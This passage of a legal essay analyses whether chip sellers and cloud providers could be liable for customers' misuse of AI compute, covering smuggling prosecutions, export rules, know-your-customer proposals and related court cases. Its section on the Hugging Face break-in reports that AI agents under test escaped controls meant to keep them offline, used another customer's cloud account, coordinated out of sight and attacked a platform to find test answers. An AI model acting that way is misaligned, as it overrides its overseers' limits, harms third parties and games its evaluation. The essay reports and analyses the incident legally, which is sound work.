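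Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, and Chang is still at large. Sun has pleaded guilty (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, so more may emerge about who else at Supermicro knew. Prosecutors have not charged the company, and its chief executive has said the three men deceived it.

That may not protect Supermicro in a civil suit. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. They make an exception for an employee who is working against the company, but it is hard to invoke when the company kept the revenue. The Manhattan prosecutor said the defendants had acted "to drive sales and generate revenues". Supermicro could therefore have to answer for what its co-founder knew, even if the scheme deceived its compliance staff.

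In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers containing the company's B300 accelerators. Of these servers, 74 reached China, mostly through Indonesia. The prosecutors call the manager, also surnamed Chang, the "key figure" responsible for authorising the chips' release. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that, according to the prosecutors, staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers. If the prosecutors are right, Nvidia had a sensible control and one of its own managers helped get around it. No court has yet tested the charge.

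### Huang's testimony

In December 2025 Nvidia was still calling reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting the chips to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

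Huang was more careful in his prepared testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), writing only that he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was sending them to China or would do so. That is close to a denial of aiding and abetting, which depends on what a company knew and wanted. It does little to answer a claim of negligence, because a careless seller may sincerely trust a customer it should have doubted.

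Senators pressed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that the Justice Department is investigating on suspicion of smuggling. Huang said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep looking into it.

Three days later, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had "absolutely" no evidence that Huang or Nvidia had committed a crime, and that Nvidia had helped with its investigations (ABC News, *Blanche*, 2026). He added that anyone at Nvidia would face charges if such evidence turned up (Ma, *Trump claimed Nvidia's Jensen Huang was 'exonerated' but AG Blanche leaves open*, 2026).

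Blanche's statement is evidence in Nvidia's favour, but weaker than it sounds. The department had not formally investigated Huang before Nvidia reinstated him as chief executive in November. Three people quoted in Reuters' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026) said Blanche relied on the department's investigations of Supermicro and Megaspeed, in which Nvidia was a cooperating witness and not a target. Those investigations are continuing. Prosecutors were also looking for crimes, and a company can be negligent without committing a crime.

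### What export law already requires

A gun maker may reduce its legal risk by avoiding information about its dealers, as Mexico's case suggested. Chip sellers have less to gain from ignorance because, under the federal export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's "willful avoidance of facts". In its general guidance, the Commerce Department tells exporters, "Do not self-blind." An exporter that notices a red flag should look into it and hold the shipment until it has an explanation.

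In May 2025 the department issued guidance on advanced chips. Its warning signs include a data centre without the power or cooling to run the chips. The department also advised sellers to check who ultimately owns a customer and whether the customer was founded only after the 2022 controls. Departing from this advice is not in itself illegal. But if a company ships despite a warning sign and the chips reach China, the warning sign could help prove that the company knew they would.

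The government has since taken over some of the screening. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. The rule also restricts sales to data centres abroad that other companies run (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It took effect on November 19 as an "interim final rule", which an agency can put into force before it finishes considering public comments. A seller shipping to Company-1 today would probably need approval from an official as well as its own compliance team, though forged leases might fool both.

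The Chip Security Act, as introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some means of verifying their location. Sellers would also have to tell the Commerce Department if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere it should not be. This reporting duty might matter more in court than the location technology. Justice Kagan treated the gun makers' failure to monitor dealers as passive partly because they had no separate duty to act. A chip seller that failed to report such information would have breached a separate duty.

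### Controls a seller could use

Sellers already use some of these controls, and smugglers have already beaten several of them.

| Control | What it can reveal or prevent | Main cost | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on resellers and their customers | Shell companies, hidden owners, missing data centres | Slower sales, and suspicion of honest new firms | Smugglers forge leases and build fake websites |
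| Audits | Servers that have left the declared site | Travel, staff and access to the customer's premises | Replicas can pass a count, and a visit covers only one day |
| Serial-number records | The sale that a recovered chip came from | Record-keeping by every reseller | Stickers can be moved, and someone has to recover the chip first |
| Location verification | Chips that are in the wrong country or stop responding | Engineering work, and customers' fears of surveillance | Owners may keep chips offline or refuse the software |
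| Refusing further supply | Repeat orders by a suspect buyer | Lost revenue, and harm to a buyer wrongly suspected | The buyer can return under another name |

The hair dryer would have been less useful if the inspectors had checked the chips themselves. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators carry an identifier that software can read, so an auditor can switch on a server and compare its chips' identifiers with the sales records. This takes longer than counting boxes, but it exposes replicas that cannot run.

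To verify a chip's location, a computer at a known place sends it a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key built into its hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

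A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, since the network may be busy. A missing answer is also ambiguous, because some lawful customers keep sensitive systems off the internet. Smugglers won't install the software if it is optional. Even a perfect check would not identify who is using the chip, which matters because some customers in China rent access to accelerators elsewhere.

Huang told the senators that Nvidia had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". That is true, but a plaintiff suing in negligence would need to show that a reasonable precaution would have prevented this particular diversion, not that one company could stop smuggling alone. Asking Company-1 about its electricity supply might well have prevented it, and would have taken almost no effort.

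### Would aiding and abetting fit?

A plaintiff suing a chip company can sue directly for negligence, but might add a claim for aiding and abetting. If the court applied the Supreme Court's test from Mexico's case against the gun makers, Nvidia would very probably defeat that claim on the facts now public. Nvidia supplied a server maker, which supplied Company-1, so it was about as far removed from the alleged smugglers as the gun makers were from the rogue dealers. Huang's admission that smuggling happens does not change this, because the gun makers won even though Justice Kagan had little doubt that they knew about illegal sales in general.

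The Taiwanese charges are a greater threat because a manager who knowingly released chips to smugglers would have done much more than sell to the public on ordinary terms. A plaintiff would still have to persuade the court to hold Nvidia responsible for what that manager knew and intended.

Supermicro is in a weaker position because it dealt directly with Company-1 and saw its orders grow, much as the drug seller in *Direct Sales* did with a doctor who bought morphine. If the allegations are true, Supermicro's co-founder also arranged the orders and undermined the company's checks, which would easily amount to aiding a crime.

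But the crime is smuggling, and an injured person has to sue over a different wrong. If a Chinese developer trained a model on the smuggled servers and a criminal gang used it to shut down a hospital's computers, the wrong would be the attack on the hospital. An accomplice has to want the wrongdoing to succeed, and nobody has suggested that Liaw wanted anyone to attack a hospital. He is roughly like someone who sells a gun illegally for the money and doesn't care how the buyer uses it.

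### Would negligence fit?

Negligence does not require that intention. The chip companies would first cite the rule about strangers and, in New York, could also cite *Hamilton*. Plaintiffs would have a better reply than the gun victims had, because export officials expect a chip seller to ask who the buyer is and what it will do with the chips, and large orders give the seller plenty of opportunity to ask. In *Hamilton*, even the plaintiffs' law enforcement experts thought gun makers should leave trafficking investigations to the authorities.

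The case for breach would differ between Supermicro and Nvidia. Supermicro's compliance staff were not indifferent, and a jury might sympathise with people who counted thousands of machines that turned out to be fakes. The more promising criticism is of Supermicro's management, because a careful company might not let executives responsible for sales interfere with a compliance hold on those sales. Nvidia would argue that it could reasonably leave the checks on Company-1 to Supermicro. That seems fair for a first order, but less so if Nvidia heard credible reports about a particular buyer and kept approving chips for that buyer's servers.

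A plaintiff might also argue that breaking an export rule is automatically negligent. Courts usually accept this argument only if the rule exists to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm they suffered. The federal gun laws met a similar test in Mexico's Arizona suit, but the chip rules serve national security and foreign policy, and it would be hard to argue that Congress meant them to protect an individual hospital patient.

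### Who has been injured?

The government can prosecute smuggling without identifying a victim, but a negligence plaintiff has to show a personal injury, and the smuggling cases do not identify anyone with such an injury.

Someone wounded by a weapon that relied on AI would have more trouble linking the injury to a chip seller than the Dallas plaintiffs, who could at least point to parts in the wreckage. An accelerator used to develop a weapon's software stays in a data centre, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, and the software carries no record of who sold it. The seller may also have supplied only a small share of the chips used. If the 74 servers in the Taiwanese case held eight accelerators each, they held 592 in total, while the developer of an advanced model may use tens of thousands. The developer could probably have managed without those 592 or bought others.

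If Chinese police used an AI surveillance system to find a dissident, the dissident might be able to show that the system ran on smuggled chips. But after *Cisco v. Doe*, the dissident could not sue an accomplice under the two federal human-rights statutes and would have to rely on state or foreign law.

A plaintiff's best case would probably involve chips used to run a model, which can take far fewer chips than training one. If the gang attacking the hospital used a few of its own smuggled servers and the police seized them, the chips' identifiers might lead back through sales records to a reseller that had ignored obvious warnings. A patient who had a stroke while the hospital's scanners were down would have both a physical injury and an identified product, while Stephen Fox had only the injury. The hospital might have a weaker claim, because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial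 losses in negligence cases.

Even the patient would have to prove that the attack would not have happened without those servers. The gang could have rented computing power or paid for access to someone else's model. The same problem arises with the robber who would have found another gun that week, but it is harder to overcome here because a criminal can get computing power without possessing a chip.

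## Cloud providers: renting compute to a customer who can be cut off

The gang in the hospital example could rent accelerators by the hour from a cloud provider. The provider can reconsider whether to serve a customer for as long as the account stays open, and can cut the customer off in the middle of a crime. A gun maker can do neither once it has shipped a pistol.

### What a provider can see

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) contrasts renting chips with exporting them. Nobody can recall an exported chip or control what its owner does with it. A customer can use a rented chip only while the provider allows it, and the provider knows how much computing power each customer uses because it bills by the hour.

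From those bills, the provider can work out the most computation a customer could have done, without looking at any of the customer's code. Suppose an accelerator can perform at most 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^18 an hour. A customer who rents 20,000 of them for 30 days uses 14.4 million chip-hours, enough for at most about 5 × 10^25 operations. That is about half of 10^26, the level at which a 2023 executive order made developers report the training of a model to the government.

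According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), providers can probably also tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one. But without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot tell what data the model is learning from or whether the developer has run a particular safety test. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which is designed to make that access technically impossible. A provider might therefore know that a customer is running a model on 64 accelerators day and night, but not whether the model is answering emails or writing malicious software.

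### Know-your-customer checks for compute

In October 2023, American cloud providers did not have to verify who their customers were before renting them advanced AI chips. Egan and Heim proposed that month that providers run know-your-customer checks like those banks carry out. A provider would verify the company, its directors and its ultimate owners, ask what the computing power was for, and find out about anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had said it would run a model but seemed to be training one. It would report customers that matched a government list of warning signs and refuse those that the rules excluded.

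Egan and Heim suggested applying the checks only above a threshold, set at roughly the computing power used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of models at first.

In March 2024 Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed four roles for compute providers, of which checking customers was only one part.

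| Role | What the provider would do | How it might matter in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Securing | Protect models, data and infrastructure from theft and attack | Weak security could itself be the alleged carelessness |
| Record keeping | Keep high-level records of who used how much compute | Records could link an attack to a customer |
| Verifying | Check customers' identities and some facts about their workloads | Checks could show what the provider knew |
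| Enforcing | Limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules | Failure to act on a warning could be a breach |

Little of this has become law. The 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. No general federal duty to check cloud customers appears to have replaced the proposed rules. California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify certain customers and be able to cut off those customers' computing, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The European Union's AI Act became law that year, but its duties fall mainly on companies that develop or deploy AI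 systems.

An American provider that skips these checks may therefore break no statute, so a plaintiff would have to argue that a careful provider would have made them anyway. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, publicly called for such a scheme in 2023, which would help the plaintiff's argument.

The threshold is a bigger problem for plaintiffs. If the gang rented 64 accelerators for a month, it would use about 46,000 chip-hours, or at most 1.7 × 10^23 operations, which is about 1/600 of the threshold in the executive order. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to find companies building the most powerful models, and accepted that it would miss smaller models that criminals could use. A provider that followed the scheme perfectly might therefore never check the gang.

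### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered when a company that supplies computing power might share responsibility for a customer's product. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbot app, Character.AI, contributed to the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that Character Technologies' founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and had later returned to Google.

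Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes her rule for companies that supply a component of someone else's product. Such a company is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

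Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the design of Character.AI, and that the app "wouldn't be a product" without the accelerators Google provided. Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* reports that Conway also considered the allegation that Google had given the company access to its cloud infrastructure.

These allegations about hardware helped show that Google had participated, but Garcia blamed the language model for the alleged defect, that the chatbot seemed too human. The same chips would have run a safer chatbot just as well. A provider that only rents out standard accelerators would have a good argument that its component was not defective and that it had no part in designing the product. A provider whose engineers help build the customer's system would be more exposed to liability.

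Sayidali suggests that long partnerships like Microsoft's with OpenAI, which involve exclusivity, shared revenue and technical support, could also lead to this kind of liability. That seems right for technical support if it shaped the feature that caused the harm, but exclusivity and shared revenue show only a close business relationship.

Conway also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care. Florida's courts ask whether the defendant's conduct created a foreseeable "zone of risk" and whether the defendant could control that risk. A cloud provider would struggle to deny that it had control, since it can suspend an account. In New York it could cite *Hamilton* to argue that it owed no duty, so the same provider might owe a duty in Florida but not in New York.

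The claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies also survived. Garcia had to allege that Google knew about the wrong and substantially assisted it, a lower bar than the intent the Supreme Court required in Mexico's suit a few weeks later. She pointed to internal reports about the dangers of LaMDA, the Google model she said Character.AI was built on. Conway thought this suggested that Google actually knew the product was defective, which goes further than ignoring red flags. Few cloud providers will have studied a customer's product that closely.

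The parties settled on January 7, 2026, on largely undisclosed terms. No jury decided what Google had contributed.

### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to millions of customers. A monitoring company sent it more than 160,000 notices linking subscribers' internet addresses to copyright violations such as illegal music sharing, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts. Sony and other music companies said this was not enough and sued Cox for continuing to serve people it knew were infringing.

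In 2019 a jury in Virginia awarded the music companies $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 each (Stohr, in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to its customers' infringement.

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to it. A provider induces infringement when it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts". A service is tailored to infringement, Faegre Drinker (2026) explains, when it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Cox had neither induced infringement nor offered such a service. Knowing that customers will infringe,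 or failing to take steps to stop them, does not prove that a provider intends the infringement.

Lower courts had long asked whether a defendant knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Ochoa (2026) says the majority seems to have abandoned that test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable on this record but called the majority's approach too rigid. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a separate basis for liability.

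This strongly favors compute suppliers in copyright cases. If a developer trained a model on pirated books, its cloud provider could point out that accelerators have many lawful uses and that it never encouraged the piracy. Continuing to rent them to the developer after a publisher complained would not, by itself, make the provider liable.

The Cox decision helps a cloud provider less against a claim for physical injury, because it interprets federal copyright law, not state negligence law, which does not require intent. A cloud provider's facts may also be worse than Cox's. Cox received notices about internet addresses that a whole household might share, so cutting one off could punish people who had done nothing wrong. A warning about a cloud account could identify the machine carrying out an attack, and the provider could suspend only that machine.

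Copyright law already offered internet providers a safe harbour that protected them from damages if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. A provider that does not expect to be held liable anyway has less reason to want that protection. Legislators who want cloud providers to act on warnings may therefore have to impose a duty to do so instead of offering immunity.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

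In July 2026, OpenAI was testing experimental models' hacking skills when its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, got past controls meant to keep them offline. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, over roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

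Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that the agents had also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud platform. They launched the wider attack from a sandbox there, an isolated environment for running code (TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026)).

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026. It did not sue any cloud provider or chip seller. The state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. The state seeks court orders, the return of any improper profits, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

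OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published a detailed technical report. It also complains that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

Suppose Hugging Face also sued a compute supplier. It might sue Modal or, if OpenAI was renting the chips that ran the agents, the company that supplied them. These would be very different cases.

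A negligence claim against the company that rented chips to OpenAI would begin with duty, and the outcome might depend on the state. Foreseeability would be the next problem. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a defendant need foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. But California's argument relies on what OpenAI knew about its own models and tests. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks beforehand, and Hugging Face would have to show that the provider also saw some of them, or should have.

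A cloud provider would find it difficult to detect unapproved coordination among a customer's AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated on a message board that nobody had approved. A provider that saw only chip-hours and network traffic volume could not have read the board. Know-your-customer checks would have raised no alarm either, because OpenAI was a well-known company with an obvious reason to run large numbers of agents.

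Causation might be easier to prove than in a gun case because the attack lasted about 60 hours. If a careful provider would have noticed after ten hours and suspended the machines within another hour, Hugging Face could argue that the remaining 49 hours of damage were avoidable. It would still need evidence that the agents could not have continued from elsewhere, and their use of Modal suggests they might have. Its losses, like the hospital's in the earlier example, also seem to be mostly financial, which would weaken the claim.

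Modal did not choose the agents as customers, so its position is more like that of a burgled gun shop. Its liability would depend on whether it had secured its platform properly. Hugging Face would have a plausible case if Modal's own security failed or Modal ignored an alert about strange activity. But if the customer had left the account open to anyone, the customer would be the more natural defendant.

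In 2023, Egan and Heim warned in a footnote that an AI system might try to obtain more computing power, and they wanted providers to make sure that everyone using their chips was a legitimate legal entity. At Modal, the agents got around that kind of check by using an existing customer's account.

Negligent entrustment fits a rental to OpenAI better than it fits Modal's case, because Modal never gave the agents permission to use anything. The Second Restatement covers someone who permits another person to use a thing that remains under the owner's control, and a rented chip never leaves the provider's data centre. A plaintiff could argue that the provider entrusted OpenAI with the chips again each day it left them running. The court would then consider what the provider had learned since signing the contract, whereas the Sandy Hook families had to rely on what a shop knew on the day of the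 sale.

Another plaintiff is trying a version of this argument against OpenAI itself. In May 2026 Vandana Joshi sued over a shooting at Florida State University, alleging that the gunman had planned it with help from ChatGPT. Her entrustment claim is that OpenAI could have suspended his account but didn't. If it succeeds, plaintiffs will probably try it on cloud providers, though they would still need evidence of what the provider knew about the customer.

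An accomplice claim would almost certainly fail for lack of intent. OpenAI is accused of carelessness and deception, but nobody has suggested that OpenAI or its cloud provider wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can be accused of abetting one. Even a provider that kept the machines running after a complaint could cite *Cox* and the *Taamneh* ruling on social-media companies to argue that continued service does not prove intent.

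### The case against making providers watch

If courts or legislatures required cloud providers to look out for harmful customers, the providers would have to monitor all their customers. Hospitals, banks and AI developers put confidential data on rented machines because they trust the provider not to read it. Egan and Heim expected a strong industry backlash against any rule that significantly affected privacy, and compared it to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016.

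Heim and colleagues replied that a provider can do a lot with information it already has. It needs a customer's name, owners and chip-hours to send a bill, and it usually knows how the customer wants the chips networked. They hoped that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove facts about a workload without revealing the rest.

Billing records are useful for checking who is building a very large model, but they are of limited use in a lawsuit over misuse. A hacker who rents 64 accelerators gets much the same bill as a translation company that rents 64. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect the content, which is the intrusion critics fear, or wait for a complaint. A duty to respond promptly to credible complaints would therefore be much easier to defend than a duty to search for wrongdoing. Providers already have legal duties to report some material, such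 as images of child sexual abuse.

Cost is another objection. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime. They thought compute checks would cost far less because few customers would cross the threshold and most providers are very large companies. But they expected the computing power used in training to keep doubling every six to twelve months, so a fixed threshold would catch more customers each year. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch a criminal gang would bring in many ordinary businesses and undermine the argument that the checks are cheap.

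A cautious provider might also block too many customers. One of the proposed warning signs is a director or senior manager with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern", which would cover many honest start-ups. Under the proposal, a match leads to a report to the government, not automatic refusal. Tort liability could push providers to suspend more customers, because a provider might owe millions to a victim if it fails to suspend a dangerous customer, but may owe nothing for wrongly suspending a harmless one if its contract lets it cut off service at will. A wrongful suspension could do serious harm if the machines held a hospital's records. Courts could reduce this pressure by requiring only proportionate steps, such as questioning the customer or isolating one machine before closing the whole account.

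Determined customers could also evade the checks. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some people split their deposits into smaller amounts. An AI developer could likewise divide its work among several providers. The providers could catch this by exchanging information, but antitrust law may limit what competitors can share. Customers could also move to countries with weaker rules, and supporters of the scheme accept that it would need international agreement to work in the long run.

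The banks' experience also suggests that rules without penalties achieve little. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties for more than a decade. Reports rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. A damages award might have a similar effect on cloud providers. It would work badly, though, if providers were liable only for what they actually knew, because they could then protect themselves by selling customers enough privacy to avoid learning what those customers were doing.

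## Where the gun cases fit compute suppliers and where they do not

If a compute supplier were sued over what a customer did, each side would cite the past cases against sellers that support its position. The table compares eight disputes. "Links" means the people or companies between the defendant and whoever did the harm.

| Dispute | Who did the harm | Links | What the defendant knew | What it could have done | Specific duty in a statute? | Outcome |
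|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hamilton* | Teenager with a pistol | At least 2 | Some guns reach criminals | Restrict its dealers | No | No duty; award thrown out |
| Badger Guns | Teenager with a pistol | 1 | The buyer's companion and his answers on the form | Refuse the sale | Yes, gun-sales law | Nearly $6 million verdict; settled for $1 million |
| Sandy Hook | Buyer's son | 3 | What its own advertising said | Advertise differently | No, only a general trade law | Settled for $73 million |
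| Mexico v. gun makers | Drug cartels | 4 | Some dealers sell to traffickers | Restrict or cut off dealers | Not on supervising dealers | Makers won |
| Mexico v. Arizona dealers | Drug cartels | About 2 | Allegedly, clear signs of trafficking | Refuse the sale | Yes, gun-sales law | Pending |
| Dallas chip suits | Russian forces | Unknown, often 3 or 4 | Its chips were turning up in weapons | Audit distributors, screen buyers | Export rules, which victims cannot enforce | Dismissed over causation |
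| Character.AI (claims against Google) | Customer's chatbot, allegedly | 0 | Allegedly, the model's dangers | Withhold technology and computing | No | Settled |
| *Cox* | Subscribers | 0 | Notices about particular accounts | Suspend them | No | Cox won |

Gun sellers did worst in court when they had dealt in person with the person buying for the wrongdoer and had broken a specific rule about the sale. Some of that pattern comes from the immunity that the PLCAA gives gun sellers. Without that immunity, a compute supplier could lose even if it had broken no statute.

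*Cox* doesn't fit the pattern, because Cox won even though it dealt directly with the infringers. But *Cox* was a copyright ruling, and an injured person could still sue a cloud provider for negligence.

If the charges are true, Supermicro's position is closest to that of Badger Guns, while Nvidia's is more like a gun maker's.

The argument that compute suppliers should owe the public a duty of careful distribution has three premises: misuse is foreseeable, a supplier can reduce it at reasonable cost, and a supplier that fails to do so contributes to the harm. The *Hamilton* plaintiffs made much the same argument about pistol makers, and they lost largely because they could not prove the third premise.

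### Is the misuse foreseeable?

Chip diversion is plainly foreseeable. Prosecutors have described it in detail, the Commerce Department has published its warning signs, and Nvidia's chief executive has told senators that he believes it is happening. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that public warnings from experts and AI companies will help plaintiffs show that developers could foresee crimes committed with AI models, and chip and cloud suppliers have heard the same warnings.

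But courts also consider which harm was foreseeable. Under the Third Restatement, a careless defendant is liable only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. This limit is rarely a problem in gun cases, because the danger of selling a gun to a criminal is that he will shoot somebody. An accelerator sold to a smuggler might be used to design weapons or translate novels, or might never be used at all. If the sale was careless because of the military risk, the supplier may not be liable for the harm to the patient in the hospital example, because it may be a different kind of harm.

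The premise is therefore strong for diversion itself but weaker for the injuries a private plaintiff would sue over. It is strongest when a cloud provider has received a credible report that a particular account is attacking someone, because the continuing attack is the harm the provider should have foreseen.

### Can a supplier reduce it at reasonable cost?

Judge Learned Hand, whose definition of an accomplice Justice Kagan used, also wrote the best-known test of whether a precaution is reasonable to expect. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, he reasoned that a defendant is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

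This example uses invented numbers to show how the test might work for a cloud provider. The provider has 1,000 large customers, four of whom will each cause $10 million of harm this year if nobody stops them. Checking a customer costs $20,000, and the checks catch half of the dangerous customers they cover. Three-quarters of those caught then get computing power elsewhere. The provider could check everyone, or only the 50 customers who show warning signs, who include three of the four dangerous ones.

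| Invented figures, per year | Check all 1,000 | Check the 50 with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of checks | $20 million | $1 million |
| Honest business lost | $5 million | $1 million |
| **Total cost** | **$25 million** | **$2 million** |
| Dangerous customers caught | 2 | 1.5 |
| Stopped altogether | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| **Harm prevented** | **$5 million** | **$3.75 million** |
| Harm prevented, including the catastrophe risk below | $55 million | $41.25 million |

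Checking everyone costs five times as much as the harm it prevents, so the provider would not be careless to skip it, but checking only the 50 is worth the money.

Now suppose each dangerous customer also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, which adds $100 million to the expected harm from each one. Although checking everyone now seems well worth its total cost, a provider that already checks the 50 would spend another $23 million on the other 950 to prevent another $13.75 million of expected harm. Those extra checks would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 1 in 5,700.

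Nobody can estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1 in 5,000 from 1 in 50,000, so a jury would be guessing. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary that favours federal rules, warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways while safety norms are still forming. That concern is much stronger when liability depends on a tiny chance of catastrophe than when a supplier ignored a forged lease or a complaint about an attack, because ordinary harms alone justify acting on those warning signs.

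The example also assumes the warning signs are fairly good at identifying dangerous customers. If they were no better than chance, the 50 checks would catch 0.1 dangerous customers on average and prevent about $250,000 of harm, far less than the checks would cost.

### Does the supplier's failure contribute to the harm?

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI supply chains, describes chip makers, data centres and cloud services as "indispensable" to almost everyone else in AI. If so, nearly every harm that AI causes would not have happened without some compute supplier. But the same is true of power companies, and a plaintiff still has to prove that a particular supplier was a but-for cause of the harm.

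In the example, three out of four rejected customers went to a competitor. Each supplier could truthfully say that its own carelessness made little difference, even if their combined carelessness made a large one. If every supplier ran similar checks, a customer rejected by one would still have to get past the others' checks, and each check would prevent more harm. The Smith & Wesson boycott suggests that no supplier will want to go first, so a statute covering all of them would work better than a series of lawsuits in which each defendant blames the others.

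Refusing a sale is more likely to stop a buyer of accelerators than a buyer of guns, at least for large projects. Few companies design advanced chips or can rent out thousands of them together, so a developer that one supplier rejects may have trouble finding another. A gang that needs 64 accelerators for a month has far more suppliers to choose from. Harm is hard to trace with both guns and AI. Hopkins and colleagues explain that companies feed one another's models and data into their own systems, often with little documentation, so it is difficult to work out who caused a harmful result.

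Even if all three premises were true, they would also imply that a power company should investigate its customers, since it could do so and can foresee that some data centres will house criminals' machines. Few people think it should. The argument needs a limit, and *Hamilton* suggests a reasonable one by requiring knowledge about a particular customer. A duty on compute suppliers to follow up on specific warnings would survive most of these objections, unlike a general duty to vet everyone who rents a chip.

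### When the customer is lawful but careless

So far the customer has been a smuggler or a criminal. But some of the worst harms might come from an AI developer that bought its compute lawfully and then took too little care with its models, as California alleges OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

The gun cases are less useful when a lawful buyer is careless with the product. A shop that sells a pistol to a lawful buyer is not normally liable if the buyer leaves it in an unlocked car. Most of the litigation over gun distribution has been about keeping guns away from people who should not have them, and few people argue that OpenAI should not have AI chips.

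A better comparison is with a careless gun dealer, who has a licence and a legitimate business but causes harm by being lax about what leaves the shop. The Louisville plaintiffs accuse Magpul of continuing to supply such a dealer, and the judge let that claim proceed. By analogy, a compute supplier might be liable if it kept renting chips to a developer it knew was repeatedly losing control of its AI agents.

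The analogy has two weaknesses. Federal licensing rules set out much of what a careful gun dealer does, and inspectors sometimes check. AI developers have no similar licence, and people who work on AI safety disagree about what a careful developer would do. Suppliers are also poorly placed to supervise developers they compete with. Google, for example, rents accelerators to rival AI companies, which might reasonably object to handing over their safety tests.

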